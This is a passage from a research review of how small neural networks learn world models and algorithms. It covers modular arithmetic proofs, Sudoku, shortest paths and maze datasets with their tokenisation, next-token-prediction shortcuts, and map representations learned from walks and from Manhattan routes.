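| Cubic | Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and infers the rest | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also groups the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case in each group | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees are averages over 151 networks trained from different seeds. Using the explanation makes the proof require millions of times less computation and lowers the guarantee by a few percentage points. The proofs that require the least computation give much weaker guarantees, which the researchers attribute partly to small irregularities in the weights. These irregularities do little harm in practice, but the researchers have to assume that they reinforce each other unless they can show why they don't. In one case, this assumption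 made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. The guarantee also depends on mathematical skill, since one algebraic trick raised it from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, although a strong one is good evidence for it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this test to the dispute about permutations. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified move a small set of vectors onto one another, much as a permutation moves cards. This fact connects the two explanations, but neither included it. Each neuron responds to one of the vectors at a time, so it takes only a few values, as Stander and colleagues observed, although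 those values come from the matrices.

With this explanation, a program three times faster than brute force guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is a clear improvement, but more than half of the networks still lack such a guarantee. Wu and colleagues also mention work by Yip and colleagues that narrows the gap in the account of modular addition. The ReLU neurons together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve, and this makes it possible to bound the network's error with little computation.

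Another advantage of such proofs is that anyone can rerun them. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026) used AI agents to check 30 pieces of interpretability research by running the code, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility problem. This does not mean that 90% of the explanations were wrong, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 and many of the problems were mundane, such as missing software packages.

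### Sudoku

Explanations become less complete as tasks get harder, but they can still cover a lot. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The transformer solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

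Linear probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time, but probes for whether a given digit is already in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. This row, column and box information is enough to work out which digits can still go in an empty cell, since a digit is possible only if it is missing from all three. It is not enough to tell which digit a filled cell contains, because a 7 elsewhere in the cell's row, another in its column and another in its box would give the same information as a 7 in the cell itself.

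To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered it to indicate that the correct digit was already in the target cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in about 99% of cases, but the same intervention changed at least 95% of choices even in the earliest layers, before the stable representation had formed. The drop in the correct move's score is therefore more informative than how often the choice changed. The score fell by about 25 at layer 4, compared with 9 to 15 in the earliest layers.

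Some attention heads in the middle layers each cover a group of rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already there. The last feed-forward layer contains 91 neurons that detect a "naked single", an empty cell with only one possible digit left. Every cell has one or two of these neurons. They raise the scores of all nine digits for that cell by nearly the same amount. This works because earlier layers have already given the right digit the highest score of the nine in 98.8% of cases. On boards with two naked singles, disabling the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill reduced the probability of that move by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly.

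This explanation covers the most common forced move, from the state of the board to the output. It does not explain how the attention heads find the right cells, or what the network does when it has to guess and backtrack. The researchers studied only one trained network, so other networks may solve Sudoku differently.

### Shortest paths and a hidden shortcut

Finding shortest paths is closer to solving mazes. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied graph neural networks, in which every node of a graph stores some numbers and repeatedly updates them using those of its neighbours. This suits the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a starting node. The starting node has distance 0, and all other nodes begin with a large number, here 1,000. At each step, every node adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them and keeps the smallest result.

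They trained a two-layer network to carry out two steps of this algorithm and used an automated method to find the important links between its neurons. Ten of the 18,240 links were enough to match the full network, even on graphs of up to 200 nodes, although the network was trained on graphs of at most six. Removing those ten links increased the error from 0.06 to more than 21,000. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that ten was the minimum.

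The researchers then trained a network to also predict whether a node can be reached from the start within two steps. It answered every test question correctly. The circuit for both tasks had just 11 of 18,432 links and was almost identical to the one for shortest paths, although one would expect the network to learn breadth-first search for the new task. The network multiplies its internal estimate of the distance by −0.29, adds 2.65 and treats the node as reachable if the result is positive, which happens when the estimate is below about 9. The weights therefore show that the network would count a node as unreachable if it can be reached within two steps only over very long edges, an error that did not occur on the test graphs.

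The circuits also took time to reach their final size. The shortest-path network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but its ten-link circuit did not work by itself until about pass 3,000. Before that, the network needed a larger circuit. Late training therefore simplified an algorithm that already worked, whereas in modular addition it removed memorised answers. The point at which training stops may affect how complete an explanation can be.

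He and colleagues also trained one network on seven graph problems, with test accuracy ranging from 36% to 98%. Circuits for related problems overlapped, including those for three algorithms that use edge lengths. The method located the relevant links in this network, but the researchers did not work out what each one computes.

### When good performance says little about the explanation

Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, studied how a network's size affects how well an explanation fits it. They used reinforcement learning to train 475 small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. In their explanation, the attention weights put the numbers in order of size, and the network swaps the neighbours whose weights differ most.

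Small networks sorted well, but the explanation fit larger ones better. Among the networks for six-number sequences with more than 16 numbers in each embedding vector, 99.2% always chose a correct swap. The fit of the explanation kept improving until the vectors had about 30 numbers. In the smallest networks, the order of the attention weights was close to random, so even the accurate networks must have worked in some other way. In the larger networks for six-number sequences, the weights had 87% of pairs in the right order.

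Among accurate networks, the explanation's top prediction matched the chosen swap about 76% of the time, and one of its top two matched more than 90% of the time. This is far better than chance, since a six-number sequence has five possible swaps. But if a network never makes a wrong swap even though its attention weights have about two of the fifteen pairs in the wrong order, it must also be using something the explanation leaves out.

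## How are mazes generated, written down and made harder?

Mazes have many more settings than sorting or modular addition, where researchers can vary little except the size of the numbers. Changing one setting can alter which solving methods work, or make a network fail for reasons unrelated to finding a path. The main studies of maze-solving transformers use maze-dataset, a Python library that Ivanitskiy and colleagues built for this research. Users choose the grid size, generation algorithm, number of mazes and random seed. The library saves these choices in the same file as the mazes, so anyone can recreate the set, or change one setting and keep the rest.

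### Generating the maze

The usual generator is randomised depth-first search. It starts at a random cell with all walls closed, moves to a random unvisited neighbour and opens the wall between the two. It repeats this from each new cell until it reaches one with no unvisited neighbours, then backtracks to the last cell that still has one and continues. When it has visited every cell, the connections form a spanning tree, so exactly one path joins any two cells.

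A depth-first search that turns back only when stuck makes long, winding corridors. It cannot produce many loop-free mazes, including the 3×3 example. If the search went from (1,0) to (2,0) before visiting (2,1), it would then open the wall between (2,0) and (2,1), which is closed in the example. Every other order of visits leads to a similar contradiction. Wilson's algorithm, which the library also offers, builds mazes from random walks with the loops erased, and it gives all 192 loop-free mazes on a 3×3 grid the same probability. Researchers can train a network on depth-first mazes and test it on Wilson mazes. This changes the typical layout but not the grid size or the number of connections.

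Percolation opens each possible connection with some probability p, independently of the others. Used alone, it can leave parts of the grid cut off, so researchers often generate a loop-free maze with depth-first search and then open each remaining inner wall with probability p. Each opening creates a loop. An n×n grid has 2n(n − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells, and a loop-free maze connects n² − 1 of them, which leaves (n − 1)² walls. On a 6×6 grid that is 25 walls, so p = 0.1 opens 2.5 of them on average.

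Mazes with loops can distinguish algorithms that give the same answer on every loop-free maze. If we open the wall between (0,1) and (1,1) in the example, breadth-first search finds a route of four steps instead of six. Dead-end deletion still removes (2,1) and (2,2), but then it stops with a loop of four cells and can't determine which side is shorter. *Variational Learning for Insertion-based Generation* (2026) also uses "braided" mazes, in which extra openings eliminate dead ends, so dead-end deletion can remove few cells.

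Loops also make scoring harder. With that wall open, two equally short routes connect (0,1) to (1,2). The library's solver has no rule for choosing between them, so a network can give a correct answer that doesn't match the stored one. In their 2023 study of maze transformers, Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore treat the share of exact matches on such mazes as a lower bound on accuracy.

In a forkless maze, every cell connects to at most two others, so the maze consists of corridors without side branches. The only decision is which way to leave the start, and every later move continues along the corridor. This makes it possible to test choosing a path separately from following one. On 6×6 forkless mazes, a small transformer trained only on forkless mazes got 71.5% of first moves right, compared with 97.3% of cells drawn at random from the middle of the path.

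### Writing the maze as tokens

In the library's standard text format, the 3×3 example could look like this:

```
connections:  (1,1) ↔ (2,1) ;  (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ;  (1,2) ↔ (2,2) ;  (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ;
              (2,0) ↔ (1,0) ;  (0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;  (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ;  (1,0) ↔ (1,1) ;
origin:       (0,0)
target:       (2,0)
path:         (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0)
```

The real sequence has no labels, but a special token opens each of the four parts and another closes it. Each connection takes four tokens: the two cells, the connector between them and a semicolon. The example therefore has 32 tokens for the connections, nine for the cells in the other parts and eight markers, or 49 in total. During testing, the network receives the first 41, up to and including the marker that opens the path, and produces the rest.

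Each cell has its own token, so "(1,2)" is a single symbol. One reason is that researchers can then look for information about a cell at one position in the sequence. The other is that the tokens contain no information about geometry. In an untrained network, (1,2) is no more similar to its neighbour (1,1) than to (0,0). If the embeddings of neighbouring cells end up close together, training must have produced that structure. The library can also write each cell as a row token and a column token, but then all cells in a row share a token before any training.

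The list is shuffled for a similar reason. In a sorted list, connections in the same part of the maze would appear close together, and a network could pick up some of the layout from their order. With a shuffled list, it has to learn which cells are neighbours from the connections themselves. Shuffling also makes memorisation harder. The eight connections can appear in 40,320 orders, and each can be written with either cell first, so there are more than ten million ways to write this small maze.

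These are only the defaults. In a later version of *maze-dataset*, the options combine into more than 5.8 million text formats (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025). For instance, the library can list walls instead of connections, write the path as directions, or include only the forks in the path. The documentation for *maze_dataset.tokenization* suggests that this last option might push a network to represent forks differently from cells where the next step is obvious.

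### Pictures and character maps

Drawing a maze as an image keeps neighbouring cells next to each other, which suits networks that process small patches. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* first turns a 3×3 grid into a 5×5 array, with three cells and the two boundaries between them along each side. It then draws each element as a block of 2×2 pixels and adds a black border three pixels wide, making a 16×16-pixel image. Maze-dataset measures size differently, so a 9×9 maze in this dataset is a 5×5 grid in maze-dataset.

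Text can also describe a maze square by square. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one token for each square (wall, path, start or goal), row by row, with a further token at the end of every row. If walls take up squares of their own, the example becomes:

```
#######
#S....#
#####.#
#.....#
#.#.#.#
#E#.#.#
#######
```

Here the order of the tokens encodes where each square is, so shuffling them would destroy the maze. On a map seven squares wide, the square directly below another comes eight tokens later, because each row takes seven tokens for its squares and one for the line break. On a map nine squares wide it would come ten tokens later, so a network that had learned "below means eight tokens later" would need a new rule. The connection list avoids this problem because it names both cells of every connection.

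The same maze can be much harder for a language model in one format than in another. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on mazes from the library. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes written as connection lists but only 34% of those written as character maps. These mazes had loops and only exact matches counted, so the scores may be somewhat too low. But this would affect both formats and is unlikely to explain the gap.

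### Larger grids and longer inputs

Making the grid larger seems the simplest way to make a maze harder. It also rules out memorisation, since the number of loop-free mazes grows from 192 on a 3×3 grid to more than 557 million on a 5×5 grid. But larger mazes take more text in the connection-list format, because a loop-free n×n maze has n² − 1 connections of four tokens each.

| Grid | Cells | Connections | Tokens in the list |
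|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 25 | 24 | 96 |
| 6×6 | 36 | 35 | 140 |
| 7×7 | 49 | 48 | 192 |

If a network trained on 5×5 and 6×6 mazes fails on 7×7 mazes, the failure alone does not show why. The routes are longer on average, so its method of finding them may break down. The larger grid also has 13 cells whose tokens never appeared in training, so their embeddings are still close to their random initial values. The list describing the maze is 52 tokens longer than any in training, and a network that learns a separate vector for each position has learned nothing useful for the extra positions.

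Spies and colleagues dealt with the unseen tokens by placing smaller mazes inside a 7×7 lattice. They trained on full 5×5 mazes and on 6×6 mazes with only some of the cells connected. Together, these mazes covered the whole lattice, so the networks saw all 49 cell tokens. A full 7×7 maze was still a longer input than any in training, and one of their two networks failed on longer inputs.

Researchers can vary grid size and token count separately by changing the number of connections. The library can limit how many cells a maze reaches, so a 25-cell maze can spread across a 7×7 lattice and need only 96 tokens, the same as a full 5×5 maze. A 5×5 grid with every wall removed has 40 connections and needs 160 tokens, more than a loop-free 6×6 maze.

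This also confounds loops with length. Adding 2.5 connections to a 6×6 maze makes the list ten tokens longer, which might make a network fail even if it can handle loops. One solution, which the library supports, is to list every pair of neighbouring cells and mark each as connected or walled. The length then depends only on the size of the grid.

*Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) keeps its picture mazes the same size because changing it would make the resolution inconsistent. Instead, it varies how much of the maze a solver has to search. Recurrent networks can run for longer on larger images, so size is a more natural test for them.

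### Walls, routes and endpoints

In loop-free mazes, grid size determines wall density. Of the 2n(n − 1) inner boundaries in an n×n grid, exactly (n − 1)² are walls, which is a third of them on a 3×3 grid and three sevenths on a 7×7 grid. To vary density separately from size, researchers usually let walls fill whole cells. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, has one group of mazes ranging from 5×5 to 13×13 with a quarter of the cells walled, and another fixed at 9×9 with densities from 0 to 45%. It also includes mazes with no route, to test whether a model will report one anyway.

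Route length tends to grow with grid size, but it can also vary while the grid size stays fixed. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) uses only 10×10 mazes and groups them by route length into 1–6, 7–17 and 18–30 steps. Its generator first draws a route of the chosen length, then adds open cells one at a time. Each new cell touches exactly one cell that is already open, so no loop can form. A long route is not necessarily hard, because few of its steps may involve a choice. In the 3×3 example, only two of the six steps do, and in a maze without forks, at most one does.

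By default, maze-dataset picks the start and the target at random. If both were always in opposite corners, a network could learn to head down and to the right, which would often be correct. *MMGR* (2025) therefore uses four combinations of fixed corners and random cells. Random placement sometimes puts the start right next to the target, so maze-dataset can discard mazes in which the two are too close. It can also require the start to be a dead end, as in the image dataset described above. A network trained only on such mazes has never had to choose a direction at the start, because a dead end has only one exit. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) tests networks trained with this restriction on mazes without it.

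### The star graph and the first move

Changing only the training objective can make a maze hard to learn. Language models normally learn by predicting each next token from the correct answer so far, a setup known as teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this can prevent a network from learning to plan, and they designed a very simple task to show it.

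The task uses a star graph, in which separate arms lead from a central start. The network receives the shuffled connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path. With two arms, start–a–b–goal and start–c–d–e, the only choice is whether to begin with a or c. Working backwards makes this easy, because only b leads to the goal and only a leads to b.

But during training, the network is given the correct a before it has to predict b, so it can find the connection that starts with a and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. The network soon learns to predict every step except the first this way, and training on those steps no longer teaches it anything about planning.

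This leaves the network only one token to learn from. To predict it, the network has to trace the whole arm backwards internally, and a mistake at any stage makes the answer useless. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five stages, only one of 100,000 combinations would work, and a near miss would look the same as any other failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under assumptions like these, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

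Their experiments fit this account. Transformers and a recurrent architecture called Mamba learned 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking one of the d arms at random. The researchers trained some models for up to 500 passes through the data to rule out grokking. When they forced a model to start down a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. Even small transformers could learn the task when trained to write the path backwards from the goal, which removes the difficult choice.

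The argument is about how networks learn, not what transformers can compute. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) presents several changes to the training signal that let ordinary transformers solve the task. It attributes the difficulty to the task's simplicity, which leaves no easier subproblems to learn first. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues had networks predict the next two tokens at once, which raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms. A simplified two-layer transformer uses the backward solution, in which the first layer finds the goal and the second finds the node that leads to it.

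But predicting more tokens does not always help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted four tokens at once still failed on graphs with five arms of length five. A network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved all of them.

Mazes are less extreme than star graphs because forks can occur anywhere along the route, so the shortcut cannot predict every move after the first. In the 3×3 example, it predicts four of the six steps. Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where the shortcut never works because they branch at every step. Next-token prediction began to learn this task, although predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings. Next-token prediction should therefore solve small mazes but struggle when a fork's outcome depends on cells many steps away.

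### Predicting several steps in mazes

Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*. They compared next-token prediction with MLM-U, an objective that hides a random share of the tokens and has the network predict them from the rest. In the example, the network might have to fill in (0,2), (1,2) and (1,0) from the remaining cells of the path. The hidden cells can come before or after the visible ones, so copying the next connection is often not enough.

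Researchers trained transformers with eight million parameters on 100,000 depth-first mazes from the library and tested them on 2,000 new ones. In testing, both kinds of network produced the path one token at a time, and every token had to be correct.

| Grid | Next-token prediction | MLM-U |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15×15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 20.6% | 100% |
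| 30×30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

On 10×10 mazes, the next-token network fit its training examples faster than the MLM-U network but never solved more than about half of the new mazes. MLM-U needed only 25,000 training mazes to solve this size, so the amount of data was not the main difference.

The table compares two complete training setups, which differed in architecture as well as objective. The MLM-U networks had an encoder, which reads the input, and a separate decoder, which writes the path, whereas the next-token networks had only a decoder. Nolte and colleagues chose the decoder-only design because it worked better for next-token prediction on 10×10 mazes, so it probably did not put the baseline at a disadvantage.

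Difficulty also depends on the type of maze. Nolte and colleagues also used mazes with walls in 30 to 50% of the cells, which have loops and shorter routes. On these, a next-token network with 15 million parameters, trained in earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, solved 93.6% of 10×10 mazes but 13.3% of 30×30 mazes. The smaller MLM-U network solved 98.5% and 85.5%. At 30×30, it also beat a network with 175 million parameters that had been trained on records of a search algorithm's steps as well, which solved 70.2%. Some of the MLM-U network's remaining errors were different routes of the same length.

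When Nolte and colleagues stored token positions as 16-bit numbers, MLM-U solved only 40% of 30×30 mazes. Its paths mostly went the right way but skipped some cells and repeated others. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised accuracy to 93.8%. The low score had come mainly from rounding, but someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the network could not plan that far ahead.

### Predicting the result of a move

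In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (Potapov, 2026), a network receives a character map and one or more moves and must predict where the agent ends up, so it does not have to find a route. Walls block some moves. Some mazes also contain keys and a treasure chest, and others have rivers that carry the agent along. None of the test mazes appear in training.

Potapov trained small transformers from scratch on this task. With about 2,000 training examples each, they reached the following accuracies:

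| Maze | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3, keys | 1 | 100% |
| 4×4, keys | 1 | 98.9% |
| 4×5, keys | 1 | 82.5% |
| 3×3, rivers | 1 | 98.3% |
| 3×4, rivers | 1 | 83.2% |
| 3×3, keys | 2 | 96.4% |
| 3×3, keys | 4 | 84.5% |
| 4×4, keys | 2 | 72.6% |

Accuracy falls with a larger board or more moves, and falls further when both increase. More data helped raise accuracy on the 4×5 mazes to 100% with three times as many examples, but 3×4 river mazes reached only 95.6% with five times as many, including examples from other types of maze. Potapov adjusted the size of the networks to the task, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

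The rules for moving are the same on every board with keys, so a network that had learned them in general should not need so much more data for a few extra cells. The character map may be part of the problem, since the distance in the text between a square and the one below it depends on the width of the board. Potapov tested a transformer with a two-dimensional memory, which starts as a copy of the map's layout and changes after every move. The part that writes the answer can read only this memory. This transformer scored 100% on four moves in 3×3 mazes and on two moves in 4×4 mazes. The ordinary transformer scored 97.9% and 95.1% with the same training data. Extra memory without a two-dimensional layout made the results slightly worse, so the layout seems to have helped. Potapov did not probe or alter the memory's contents, so it is still unknown whether the network uses it as a map.

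## What changes when the network is given more or less information?

The maze transformers described so far receive every connection in the maze before they choose a step. Researchers can withhold information by showing an agent only the cells around it, or by describing the environment through the record of a walk. They can vary the length of this record and whether the walk covers every cell. They can also change the training data, so that a network learns either from aimless wandering or from efficient routes to a goal.

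### A whole map or a local view

An environment is fully observable if the agent's input contains everything that affects what happens next, and partially observable otherwise. Suppose an agent in the 3×3 example maze sees only the openings of its own cell. The three cells in the bottom row then look identical, because each opens only at the top. The agent can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there, so it has to work out where it is as well as where to go.

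Some experiments give the agent a map of everything it has seen so far, so it doesn't need to remember what it saw. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), fog covers the grid and clears permanently from any cell that comes within three cells of the agent.

Changing how much of the grid an agent sees usually changes the format of its input too. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) tests agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, with a 7×7 view, a 5×5 view and the full grid. The local views are relative to the agent, while the full grid has a fixed orientation, so switching to the full grid changes the coordinates as well as the amount of information. The 5×5 view also makes the input smaller. An agent may therefore do worse in one setting because of the format rather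 than the amount of information.

In theory, an agent that sees only part of its environment still needs a world model. According to an earlier proof, anyone who can set a sufficiently capable agent many different goals can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this proof to partially observable environments and to agents that act partly at random. The proof concerns actions, so it does not show where in a network the model is or what form it takes.

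Information that a network remembers can be difficult to find. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) studies FloWM, a network that predicts video frames of a room full of sliding blocks. FloWM sees 70 frames, then has to keep track of the blocks for another 70 steps without seeing any more. Its memory is a map of 33×33 cells centred on the agent. A linear probe that read one cell at a time located 66% of the blocks outside the field of view, while a much larger probe that read the whole map located 89%. The larger probe must have worked out some positions from neighbouring cells or from nonlinear combinations of the numbers in the map. An estimate of how much the network remembers therefore depends on which probe is used.

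The same view can also produce different activations, depending on what the agent experienced before. Pae (2026), in *Same World, Differently Given*, showed this with an agent that sees only the eight cells around it and has a slowly changing memory that adjusts its perception. Pae designed the architecture to have this effect, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

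### Learning a grid from a walk

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025), the networks receive no map. Each input describes a walk on an open 4×4 grid in a form such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The cells have random two-letter names that change with every grid, so a network can work out where a cell is only from the walk. The three networks are transformers with the design of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), each trained on a million grids.

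| | Walk network | Full-record network | Partial-record network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the grid | Random walk of 120 steps | Walk that visits all 16 cells once | Random walk of 10–50 steps |
| Task | Predict each next step | Write a shortest route | Write a shortest route |
| Tokens that count in training | The walk | The route only | The route only |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 12 | 20 more, starting from the full-record network |

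Even in the full record, the walk visits each cell only once and crosses just 15 of the grid's 24 connections, so the network has to infer the other nine from the layout. The partial walks may miss some cells, but they always include every cell that a shortest route could pass through.

The walk network's accuracy varied with the length of the walk it was given. After two or three steps, its next step was always valid. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then recovered to more than 96% beyond 30. When the walk is very short, reversing the last move is the only move certain to be legal, and the text already contains the name of the cell it leads to. The network did favour this move at first, but less so as the walk grew longer.

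Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the network starts with a simple heuristic and switches to a map once it has enough information, and that accuracy drops during the switch. This is plausible, but the preference for reversing was small. Even at two or three steps, it made reversing only about 12% more likely than a typical legal alternative. A preference this small could decide between nearly equal options, but it does not prove that reversing accounts for the early correct answers.

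On 5×5 grids, the walk network still predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly. The full-record network solved its own task perfectly but found only 3.6% of routes between opposite edges of a 5×5 grid, and none when the record had a different length from those in training. The partial-record network scored above 97% for records of 10 to 50 steps, but averaged 42% on 5×5 grids and 17% on 6×6 grids. These transfer scores are not directly comparable, because the walk network has to produce only one step, and often several steps are valid, while the other two have to produce an entire shortest route.

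### Longer histories in a language model

A longer history can also reorganise the activations of a network that has finished training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a 4×4 grid whose cells were named with ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird". As the walk grew longer, the vectors for words in neighbouring cells moved closer together, until a plot of them resembled the grid. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at predicting legal next words. This order suggests that the model first builds a map and then uses it.

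*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers the simpler explanation that the model copies from earlier in the walk. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. That prediction is always legal because consecutive words in a walk are neighbours. Ablating the attention heads that do this copying made the predictions substantially worse.

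Copying may not be the whole explanation, however. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks on two graphs and found both layouts in the activations at once, in separate directions. When they patched activations from late layers, the model's preference for one graph transferred almost completely. They conclude that copying and inference about the layout operate in parallel. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that map-like representations improve with longer walks but that models have trouble using them.

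### A stored map or a running calculation

Copying could also explain part of the walk network's success, since a long walk on 16 cells repeats many of its steps. But it cannot explain how the network closes loops. In the walk "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next cell is aa, but the record contains no step between dd and aa, so the network has to work out that the moves cancel.

To find out how it does this, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations at all earlier direction tokens to zero, at the input to one layer at a time. If the network has already stored each cell's position at the token for its name, it should no longer need the earlier directions. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they zeroed the activations in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. Consistent with this, linear probes for the cells' coordinates accounted for 15% of the variance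 at layer 1 and about 93% at layer 8, with nearly perpendicular directions for the two axes.

The network handled two-step loops, which go out and back, much earlier. Accuracy on these loops recovered by layer 2, and several heads in layer 1 attended to the previous cell.

The two networks trained on shortest routes recovered accuracy only gradually and still depended on the direction tokens in the last layers. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these networks have no stored map and keep calculating positions from the moves. The extra training on random walks made the partial-record network more flexible but did not change this pattern. The full-record network also gave nearly identical vectors to cells in mirror-image positions above and below the middle of the grid.

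However, this ablation erases everything stored at the direction tokens, including any positions the network may have calculated and stored there. A network that stored its map at those tokens would therefore also seem to depend on the moves. The tests also differed, because the walk network had to close a loop while the others had to produce whole routes.

The researchers could explain one stage of the walk network in detail. They took the layer 1 attention output from an input ending in one direction and patched it into a run on an input ending in another. In 97.4% of trials, the network then named the neighbour in the first input's final direction. They do not know how the layers between this stage and layer 8 combine single moves into coordinates. They also trained on only one small grid size, so networks trained on larger grids may not split the computation across layers in the same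 way.

### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison of training data on a much larger map, a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions.

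All three nearly always predicted a legal next move, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But predicting a legal next move is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. In the 3×3 maze, up is the only legal move from both (2,1) and (2,2), so a network could confuse the two cells and still predict a legal move. Two moves are enough to distinguish them, because "up, right" is legal from (2,1) but runs into the outer wall from (2,2).

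Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the network should identify continuations that are legal in only one of them. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with a random legal one.

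| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | About 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The random-walk network did much better, although it still failed half of the compression tests. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The resulting map still included streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over others. Correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the same rate produced a far more accurate map, so the network's errors were more than occasional slips in an otherwise correct list of moves. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

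The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on computer-generated games scored 98% on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0%. When 10% of the moves were replaced at random, the first model still produced valid games 97% of the time, and the second did so 5% of the time.

One reason may be that shortest routes include few of the situations that a detour creates. A shortest route never turns back, and it enters a dead end only if it starts or finishes there. Random walks include many more of these situations, so good results after detours do not by themselves prove that a network trained on random walks has a map.

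### The right map, the wrong position

Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the network's output. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found a highly accurate map. They represented each intersection by the average activation vector there, minus the overall average. By comparing new activations with these vectors, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For intersections left out of their training, probes could also predict where a legal move would lead in 89% of cases.

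The network uses this information to choose its moves. In 200 tests, the researchers subtracted the vector for the current intersection and added the vector for another one next to the destination. In 93% of these tests, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections. A separate part of the activations represents the direction of the destination. When this part was removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

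Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the network losing track of its position. The routes used to reconstruct the map start a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. When the network is late in a long journey but still far from the destination, its signal for the current intersection weakens. Because the vectors for different intersections overlap, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a move that is legal there but not at its actual location. These situations made up 5.4% of those in the tests but produced 57% of the failures.

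When the researchers added the vector for the correct intersection after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but most failures on the detour and compression tests remained. Either the intervention only partly fixed the problem, or something else also goes wrong.

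The compression test is hard to interpret. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that failed it, and in every pair the network had correctly identified its location at the end of both routes. The errors came later, in the long continuations. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes the same lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore shows that the network's behaviour is unreliable, but not that it fails to recognise when two routes end at the same place.

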